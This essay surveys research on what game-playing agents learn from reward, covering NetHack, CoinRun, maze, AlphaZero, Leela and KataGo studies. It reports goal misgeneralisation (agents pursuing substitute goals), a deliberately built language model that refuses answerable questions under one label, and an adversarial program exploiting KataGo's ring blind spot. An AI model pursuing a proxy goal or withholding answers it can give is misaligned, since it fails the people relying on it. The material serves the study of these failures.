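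Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, trained two small language models to play NetHack, using the change in score as the reward. When one of them, Qwen-3.5-4B, had to choose individual game commands, its average score rose from 36 to 335, but the average depth it reached rose only from level 1.17 to 1.54. Most of the new points must have come from something other than descending.

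The researchers also trained the model with 78 ready-made routines, such as exploring or fighting, in place of individual commands. With the same reward, the average depth rose from level 2.45 to level 5.51, and the score rose from 216 to 675. The same reward can therefore lead to quite different play, depending on what the agent can try. Programmers wrote the routines, though, so the agent did not learn all of this competence itself.

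In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained the routines too. They wrote descriptions of five specialist policies. The Discoverer explores, collects items and tries to survive. The Descender and the Ascender look for stairs down and up. The Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

None of the specialists received the game's score. To produce a reward for the Merchant, for example, a language model compared pairs of moments from recorded games and picked the one that better fitted the Merchant's description. The researchers then fitted a reward function *r* to these choices, on the assumption that the model prefers moment *a* to moment *b* with probability

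e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If a sale has a reward of 2 and walking past the shop has a reward of 1, the model should prefer the sale about 73% of the time. PPO then trained one network to play all five specialist roles, with an extra input indicating the current role. At test time, a larger language model received a task in plain English and wrote a short program that switched between the roles.

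Klissarov and colleagues compared MaestroMotif with agents trained to maximise the score and with one that imitated an expert. The other agents collected many points but rarely traded, used altars or reached the places in the tests. MaestroMotif reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 46% of games, and Delphi, a level several floors down, in 29%.

To test whether the other agents failed only because the score hardly rewards such tasks, the researchers also trained agents on each task directly, adding a reward for completing it to the score. These agents reached the Mines in 3.2% of games and never reached Delphi. The added reward was not enough, probably because successes were too rare to learn from, as in Kangaroo.

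The comparison does not isolate the effect of having several rewards. People who knew NetHack chose the specialists, and two of the five closely match the shop and altar tests. The language models also contributed knowledge that the score-trained agents lacked. But another experiment in the paper kept the five rewards and changed only how training was organised.

In the main version, the specialists took turns within the same game, and the network learned the basic ones before the more complex ones, although nobody had set this order. The Merchant can only practise in a shop, so the agent has to explore well enough to find one. As exploring improved, the agent reached more shops and altars, and the Merchant and the Worshipper got more practice. When each specialist trained in separate games, most of them failed to improve much on their own rewards, since even good rewards were of little use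 until the agent could reach the situations in which it might earn them.

The score-trained NetHack agents are narrow in a different way from the Pong agent. They earn their points in dungeons they have never seen, which takes some depth, but they lack breadth because they achieve few of the game's other goals. Their height is respectable if the central goal is the score, but very low if it is winning.

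### Experience and skill

People and Atari agents each have advantages when their play is compared. Someone trying Pong for the first time has watched balls move for years and may have played many other games, while the agent starts from random weights and sees only Pong. The people in the HackAtari study also had 15 minutes to get used to the variation, while the agents' weights no longer changed. However, the agents had practised the original game for weeks, and the people for less than an hour.

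On Shepherd's account, it does not matter where an ability came from, so despite this objection, an agent that loses to a lazy opponent still has a shallow skill at Pong. But the objection does affect what one can conclude about reward. Blüml and colleagues see their results as evidence against the thesis of *Reward is enough*. That thesis concerns rich environments, and a game in which the opponent always follows the same rule is not a rich environment. The agents' failures may be due to a lack of varied experience rather than to learning from reward.

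*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) supports this reading. It describes an agent trained on Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, using PPO and a network with memory. After 20 billion steps the agent reached 71% of the maximum return, having learned to make armour, cast fireballs and fight its way down to the sixth level of the dungeon. It started from random weights, with no more prior knowledge than the Pong agent. But Craftax generates a new world for every game and rewards each achievement only once, so an agent cannot keep raising its score by repeating something easy. In this case, training on a single score produced considerable breadth, and depth across different worlds, though not necessarily across changed rules.

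Large language models bring far more experience to a new game, and the best of them now adapt well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that players must work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one adapted to its provider. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

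On 21 September 2026 the same model, Astra, won NetHack. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Kenny had tried for months to get language models to play well, but found that they could explain the rules perfectly and then fail to apply them. Astra wrote its own software for playing and could consult the game's source code. It came close on its first attempt and won on its third, after 37,140 turns. Its success supports the view that broad experience helps, but provides little evidence about training on game points, since Astra already had a language model's general knowledge.

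Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) point out in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that the wins by bots and AI systems up to then, including Astra's, depended on lucky dungeons and on characters that suit beginners. Astra played a Valkyrie, one of the strongest characters. It won one game in three attempts, which is too few to measure how well it plays NetHack. Testing how well it plays in less favourable conditions would require weaker characters and many more dungeons.

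## CoinRun: how training levels decide which goal is learned

CoinRun is a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past monsters, lava and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* used CoinRun to measure overfitting.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level, though it sometimes bumped into the coin on the way.

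This failure differs from that of the Pong agent, which could no longer return the ball once its opponent stood still. In the recordings in *coinrun videos*, which come from a later replication, the agent still dodges monsters and clears obstacles. It reaches the end of the level without the coin and stays there until time runs out, with no reward. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

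In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a simple program that moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. Without this comparison, the agent's success rate could be mistaken for that of an agent that pursues the coin but often dies on the way. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

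Koch and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of failure can be told apart from behaviour alone. They used a program to generate paths through a grid that imitated each failure, then compared two explanations of each path: a goal-seeker heading for some square, or a "device" that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. The probability of a goal-seeker was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. Because the paths were imitations, the test supports the distinction but does not measure any trained agent.

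### Two goals with the same reward

When the coin is at the end of the level, an agent gets the same reward whether it is heading for the coin or for the end, just as an agent in Pong got the same score whether it was following the ball or the paddle. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls such goals ambiguous and proves that a training method may produce an agent with the wrong goal if all that is known about the method is that it produces a capable agent that does well in training. The proof does not show how often this happens.

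The goal the agent learns then depends on the biases of the network and the training algorithm. Koch and colleagues expect an agent to prefer a substitute goal if it is simpler than the intended one, easier to predict, or achieved more often. "Move right" is simple because it nearly always requires the same action, whereas an agent that seeks the coin must first find it in the image.

A small initial preference can also grow during training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that chooses among several fixed policies, where training changes only how often it chooses each. The paper proves that if two policies are equally good and better than the rest, training increases the ratio of the initially more common one to the other. Suppose the agent heads for the end of the level in 30% of runs and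 for the coin in 20%, earning a reward of 1 either way, and earns nothing in the other 50%. After one update with a step size of 1, the shares are about 36% and 23%, so their ratio has risen from 1.5 to 1.58. Real networks build their policies during training, so this is only a simplified picture of what happened in CoinRun.

Even "get to the end" may be too simple a description of what the CoinRun agent learned. PPO trains a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Koch and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimate just in front of the wall, where the coin usually was in training, but the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. The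 policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had therefore learned to move right rather than to stop at the wall that the critic had learned to value.

Training had selected a policy that moved right, and this policy no longer scored highly once the coin was elsewhere, so the agent was not optimising the metric it had trained on. When Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent, they mean only that the goal helps to predict what the agent does, without assuming that the network represents it.

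### Cheese, gems and keys

The same study trained agents in mazes. In one version, a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the corner. In another, the reward was a yellow gem placed at random. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, the agent almost always went for the star, so it had learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape.

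In a third version, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys at the edge of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Collecting keys, the substitute goal, helped the agent open chests in training but became wasteful when keys were plentiful.

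*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found that one of these maze agents did not simply ignore the cheese. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was near. In the middle of the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese, and the researchers could often redirect the agent by changing a single number in one of them. This agent had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right, which may have trained it to seek cheese more than always placing the cheese in the corner would have.

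In a 2026 follow-up, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then trained most of them to find a second object in a later stage. Afterwards, they offered each agent pairs of objects in new mazes. They scored each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs they had held back. Agents still valued features of the first goal to some extent after the second stage of training, even when those features no longer earned a reward.

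In these mazes shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow star. Both studies used PPO and similar image-processing networks, so the bias must depend on details such as how the objects look. Brown and Young could still predict much of the bias with a 57-parameter model. They fitted it to agents with one stage of training, and it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. At least in small mazes, then, an agent's training history gives information about its goal that its final training score does not.

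### How many levels need to be different

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more such levels there were, the less often the agent ran past the coin to the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes 2% as enough to prevent the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also learned to collect it wherever it was.

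Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the intended one. They built three maze tasks and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training. The table gives the share at which ordinary training, which uses a fixed mix of levels, produced the intended behaviour.

| Task | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
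|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin elsewhere | 2% (the smallest share tested) |
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The share needed therefore varies at least tenfold between quite similar tasks. It may be higher still in language models. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained models to use tools and planted superficial cues in the prompts. The models learned to use a tool in response to the cue, and largely stopped only when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. Adding a reward for using tools only when they were needed also removed the shortcut, without harming performance.

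### Choosing levels by regret

If 1% of mazes have the cheese away from the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner can earn 99% of the best possible average reward. Training that stops within 1% of the best result can therefore leave the wrong goal in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed choosing levels by regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent actually gets:

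regret = best possible return − agent's return

If reaching the cheese gives a return of 1, the corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in the ordinary mazes and 1 in the others. A program that selects levels with high regret will therefore pick the others, where the agent has to learn to find the cheese to earn anything. This works without anyone knowing the wrong goal in advance. The ideal form of this training is called minimax regret, because the agent minimises its regret on the levels where that regret is greatest. If an agent's regret is at most 0.05 on every level, its average regret is at most 0.05 on any mix of those levels, however much the mix differs from the training one.

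Practical methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one that stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly, and another, ACCEL, that also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the task with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. When the researchers computed the best possible return exactly, ACCEL worked well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to 0.001%.

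The methods failed when distinguishing levels were so rare that the program hardly ever found one. If there were none to begin with, ACCEL succeeded only when its random changes could create them.

The other weakness was estimating regret, because outside simple mazes nobody knows the best possible return on a level. The usual substitute is the highest return the agent has ever had on that level. Suppose a maze has three chests worth one point each, and the agent has never opened more than one and still opens one each time. Its estimated regret is 0, but its true regret is 2. With estimates of this kind, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests.

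*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) aims to estimate regret more accurately. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) picks levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always, without estimating regret. This might correct a CoinRun agent, because the agent often touches the coin by accident and so solves some levels. But the method would probably skip levels in which the agent never reaches the cheese, and those best expose a wrong goal.

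### Whether the levels were simply badly designed

One can object that CoinRun shows only what happens when designers put the coin in the same place every time. Nothing in training indicated that the goal was the coin rather than the end of the level, and a person with the same experience might run to the end too. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to behave differently. Training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere was also enough to correct the behaviour.

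They reply that complicated tasks have many features that correlate with success, and that designers cannot separate them all. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who want food, friendship and love. A taste for rich food helped people reproduce when such food was scarce, but now it often leads to obesity.

The objection seems right about CoinRun, where anyone who looks at a few levels can see the problem. It is less convincing for keys and chests, where collecting keys was part of the task and the designers would have had to foresee that keys might become plentiful. Choosing levels by regret removes the need to foresee the particular mistake, but someone still has to supply a simulator that can produce levels that reveal it and a reward that is correct in those levels. The evidence for the reply also comes mostly from small, artificial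 tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues, for instance, deliberately built a language model containing two policies, each of which answered questions marked with one label and refused those marked with another. Reward training on the first label raised accuracy on questions with that label from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on the same questions with the second label from 40% to 0%. This shows that a model can fail to answer questions it is able to answer, but it does not show that ordinary training creates such policies.

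If no training level separates the goals, an agent needs other information to tell which one is intended. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studied CoinRun agents that can ask for help when they are uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent collect images, without any reward, from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. Their algorithm, ACE, then proposed two goals that both fitted the original training, and a person chose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both goals at once without the person's choice.

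## AlphaZero: what networks learn from wins and losses alone

What the CoinRun agent learned depended on which levels its designers supplied, whereas AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, generates its own training games by playing against itself. It learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and plays all three better than any person. Its designers gave it the rules but no human games or advice on strategy. The only external feedback on its play is whether it won, drew or lost.

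### How AlphaZero trains

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search program. The network receives a position and gives a probability *p* for each move and a prediction *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search program, Monte Carlo tree search, uses both to look ahead. In each simulation, it follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability or that led to good positions in earlier simulations. At the end of the line, the network predicts the result, and the program updates its estimate of every move along the way. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a chess version that runs 800 of these simulations before each move. The program then plays the move it has explored most, except early in the game, when it chooses with some randomness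 to vary the games.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the error

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game, π is the share of simulations that began with each move, and the sum covers all the moves in the position. The last term keeps the weights θ small. For example, the network might give a knight move a 10% probability and predict a result of 0.2. The search then spends 600 of its 800 simulations on the knight move, and the player wins. The prediction has a squared error of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Training moves the prediction towards 1 and the probability of the knight move towards 75%.

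If the player had lost, training would have moved the prediction towards −1, but it would still have moved the probability towards 75%. The result therefore affects the choice of moves only indirectly. Training on results improves the predictions, better predictions improve the search, and the network learns to imitate the search. The search produces a target for every possible move in each training position, so the network has much more to learn from than one number per game. The games also get harder as the agent improves, because both sides use the same recent network.

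### What probes found in the chess network

McGrath and colleagues studied what this training produces by using probes, simple models that read a concept from a network's internal activity. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation rules by hand, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. Each probe is a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network. The researchers fitted the probes to up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. They did this for every layer, at many points in a training run of a million steps.

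By 64,000 steps, a probe halfway through the network could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network must look ahead a little even without the search. The researchers also tried to predict the network's own output *v* from a weighted combination of concepts, and tracked how the weights changed.

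| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | Material, the total value of each side's pieces, became a strong predictor of *v* |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network came to favour standard opening moves |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility gained weight, and probes began to read many concepts more accurately |
| 128,000 | The weights of the individual pieces approached their conventional values |

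Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's co-authors, compared games between successive versions before he saw these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material. In his view, the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and by 128,000 the program could judge much better which attacks would succeed. His impressions agree well with the probes. He also suggested that the program learned tactics before long-term strategy, but the evidence is slight. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, its rating rose by 365 points in tactical openings and 343 in quieter ones.

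Human players took centuries to widen their range of first moves, while AlphaZero narrowed its range as it trained. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. Entropy, one measure of this variety, is 0 bits if everyone plays the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 are equally likely. It rose from 0.33 to 1.87 bits for people and fell from 4.32 to about 3 bits for AlphaZero.

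Four training runs that differed only in their random starting points also produced networks with different preferences in the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. Two of the networks gave one reply for Black a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply nearly as high a probability. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good. The objective of winning therefore did not determine everything the networks learned, and the rest seems to have been due to chance.

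Some probes failed, particularly those for details of pawn structure, but the network may still represent these concepts. The researchers penalised probes for using many weights, and a concept that involves eight pawns probably needs more weights than one that involves a single queen. Probes for threats worked well in the early layers and much worse in later ones, perhaps because the network had already used the information and discarded it.

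All the information about a position is already on the board, so a successful probe shows at most that the network has put a concept into a form that is easy to read. The probe might instead be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept, and the network might not use the information at all. To test whether it does, researchers have to look at its behaviour or interfere with the network.

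### Concepts and behaviour in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of behaviour to study an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex on a 9-by-9 board. Players take turns placing a piece in an empty cell, and the first to connect their own two edges of the board wins. A basic concept in Hex is the bridge, a pair of pieces that can be joined by filling either of two empty cells. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can join the pieces by taking the other.

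The researchers fitted probes that distinguished boards with a bridge from boards without one. As a control, they also fitted probes to boards whose cells they had shuffled in a fixed way, which kept the information but destroyed the shapes. They counted only a probe's improvement over this control. In the behavioural tests, the opponent attacked the bridge and would win unless the agent completed it.

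By the end of training, the agent could use all seven of the helpful shapes to win games, and probes could read them from the network. But on average its behaviour began to improve before the probes did. This is possible because the search can find the saving move by trying it out, even if the network does not represent bridges. The network then seems to pick up the concept by imitating the search. Lovering and colleagues did not interfere with the network, however, so they could not show that it relies on what the probes read. In all their tests the agent also had to stop an opponent who was about to win, so a general habit of blocking might account for part of its success.

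The agent was worse at avoiding pointless moves. Some empty cells in Hex are dead, meaning they cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and others already effectively belong to one player. At the end of training, the agent still filled such cells in 25% of the tests.

The reason is that the formula for the training error counts a win as *z* = 1 whether it takes 20 moves or 60. In one position, Black could win at once, but the search usually chose a move that won a turn later, since both moves had a value close to 1. In another, most moves had a value above 0.98, and the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Training doesn't penalise a wasted move that leaves the win certain. The probes also detected dead cells less accurately than helpful shapes. The agent may therefore have learned little about dead cells, or it may recognise them and fill them anyway because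 the result is the same.

The designers could discourage such moves by making later wins worth less, but this would change the agent's objective. Suppose that a win counts 1, a loss counts 0, and each extra move reduces the value of a win by 1%. A guaranteed win in ten moves is then worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A risky move that wins immediately 95% of the time is worth 0.95, so the agent would give up one win in twenty to finish sooner. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the designers value speed.

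### Looking ahead without search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the program's network looks ahead by itself when the search is removed. It uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker one does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. Giving up the knight is good only because of the checkmate.

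Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace the activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. They then measured the effect on the log odds of the correct first move. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive square other than the first move's destination and the square where the two positions differed gave an average reduction of 0.55. The network therefore uses information about the third move when it chooses the first. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

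These experiments suggest that some of Leela's moves depend on something like a plan, as Shepherd's account of skill requires. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, so the experiments do not show how often the network looks ahead. The network they studied had learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela used search. It could therefore learn to reproduce the results of a search that programmers had written, without having to discover looking ahead from wins and losses.

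In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network takes account of the fifth move, and weak evidence that it takes account of the seventh. The network also seems to consider more than one line of play, since it often switched to another line when Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one good line. The importance of the later moves varied with the type of position, such as whether the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. The network therefore does not appear to have one general procedure for looking ahead.

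A network can also find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final layer chose another. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and studied 8,648 of them more closely. In 87% the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. The signs of looking ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described were still present in these puzzles.

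Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play. To test this, they shifted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously got wrong and fail 129 that it had previously got right. Caution therefore helps in some positions, but the network also plays cautiously in others where doing so is a mistake.

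The training objective did not cause this failure. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these puzzles, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct moves. The positions had probably never come up in training, so the network relied on a preference that had worked well in ordinary games. The network represents the solution without acting on it, whereas in Hex the agent could act on a concept before probes could find it. With enough search, the full Leela system does find the forgotten solutions.

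### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes for material or bridges can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new concepts in AlphaZero's chess network. They collected positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they looked for a pattern of network activity that was stronger along the line of play the search selected than along the lines it rejected.

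The researchers kept one of these patterns only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which usually chose different moves in such positions, did better on new examples of the pattern after learning from others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed about a quarter of the rest because those patterns did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

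| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to that square. The advanced pawn left Black's king more exposed, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. This grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves for the concept behind this puzzle before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a new one afterwards.

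All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, but the numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster gained only one. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts. When Schut and colleagues taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, lessons on a concept worked better than lessons on random positions, but they didn't make this comparison for the grandmasters. The study is therefore better evidence that experts can learn from ideas in AlphaZero's play than that the researchers correctly identified those ideas inside the network.

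### How much the win signal explains

AlphaZero is a strong example of a single metric producing competence with many parts. Nobody rewarded it for protecting its king or valuing a rook above a knight, but both help it win, just as footwork helps in Shepherd's basketball example. The agents in Kangaroo never received the reward they needed, but a game of chess or Hex always produces a result, so the agent receives a signal from every game, even though the signal is sparse within each one. An opponent of equal strength ensures that neither side wins all the time.

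AlphaZero relied on more than the win signal. Its programmers gave it the exact rules, which let it try out moves before playing them, and a search that turns rough predictions into better choices. The results in Hex suggest that much of what the network learned came from imitating this search. None of these studies trained the same network on wins and losses without a search, so they cannot show how much it would have learned that way. They support the claim that a sparse signal is enough when the agent also has a perfect simulator, a good search method and an opponent that improves with it, none of which a robot or an office assistant usually has.

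AlphaZero's abilities also all serve one goal, so it has much less breadth, in Shepherd's sense, than the list of its concepts suggests. A grandmaster can try to win quickly, play for a draw or let a beginner win narrowly. AlphaZero receives no instruction about which to do, and the wasted moves in Hex show that it need not learn to win efficiently, even though that goal is so close to winning. Still, skill at chess in the ordinary sense may not require these other goals, since winning is by far the most central one.

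The depth of this competence is harder to judge. Self-play produces a great variety of positions, but only those that arise when a player faces a near-copy of itself. The puzzles that Leela lost the ability to solve show that a strong network can fail in positions outside that range. Search often makes up for this, but not always. Go programs that learned in a similar way remain weak against strategies that rarely arise in self-play.

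## KataGo: superhuman Go play with a lasting weakness

The best-studied example of this weakness is KataGo, a free Go program by David Wu that many professionals use to analyse their games. Like AlphaZero, it started from random moves and learned by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any person. In 2026 the professional Shin Jin-seo beat it 2–1, but only with a head start of two stones. Yet a program that loses to amateurs can win most of its games against KataGo.

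In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points.

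### What KataGo learns from each game

A win or a loss gives the network only one noisy piece of information about a whole game. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, therefore trained KataGo to predict the final score and the final owner of every point as well, which adds 361 results per game on a full board. The error for ownership is

−w Σ o log ô

Here *o* is 1 for the player who ends up owning a point and 0 for the other player, *ô* is the probability the network gave that player of owning it, and *w* is a constant. The sum covers every point and both players. Suppose Black loses because ten stones in a corner die. Earlier in the game, the network gave Black a 90% chance of owning each of those ten points, and it gave the eventual owner of every other point a 90% chance too. Each corner point then contributes about 2.3 to the sum and each other point about 0.1, so the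 correction is concentrated on the corner. The game's result alone would not show where the network was wrong.

Wu found that these targets still sped up learning when the program had reached roughly professional strength. Together with his other changes, they let KataGo overtake ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo does not use the ownership predictions to choose its moves, so they affect only what the network learns.

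Wu also varied the board size and the rules during training and gave the network the current rules as an input, so one network can play on boards of many sizes and under several sets of rules. In Shepherd's terms, this adds depth, but only in the respects that Wu chose to vary.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own side of the games. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the weights.

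The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which found another way to win. Training the new attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows how often the new attacker beat KataGo without the rule. A visit is roughly one position that KataGo examines before choosing a move.

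| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

The attacker is a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, and a novice on the research team beat it. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness.

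People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

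### The ring of stones

The attacker first places a few stones that look dead, and KataGo surrounds them with a connected ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside, leaving it short of liberties. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the stones inside, which also have few liberties. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who has played for a few months might find a saving move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the attacker captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

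The network's mistake depends on the ring being closed. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning, but a strong program they had trained by self-play estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone, which broke the ring but left Black winning, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside KataGo by comparing the network's activity on pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, one with a complete ring and one without. Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed across the entire board, while earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on rings. Moving a stone had no such effect if the ring was already broken. These channels therefore respond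 to rings, but the researchers did not alter them to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, and the error may begin in an earlier layer.

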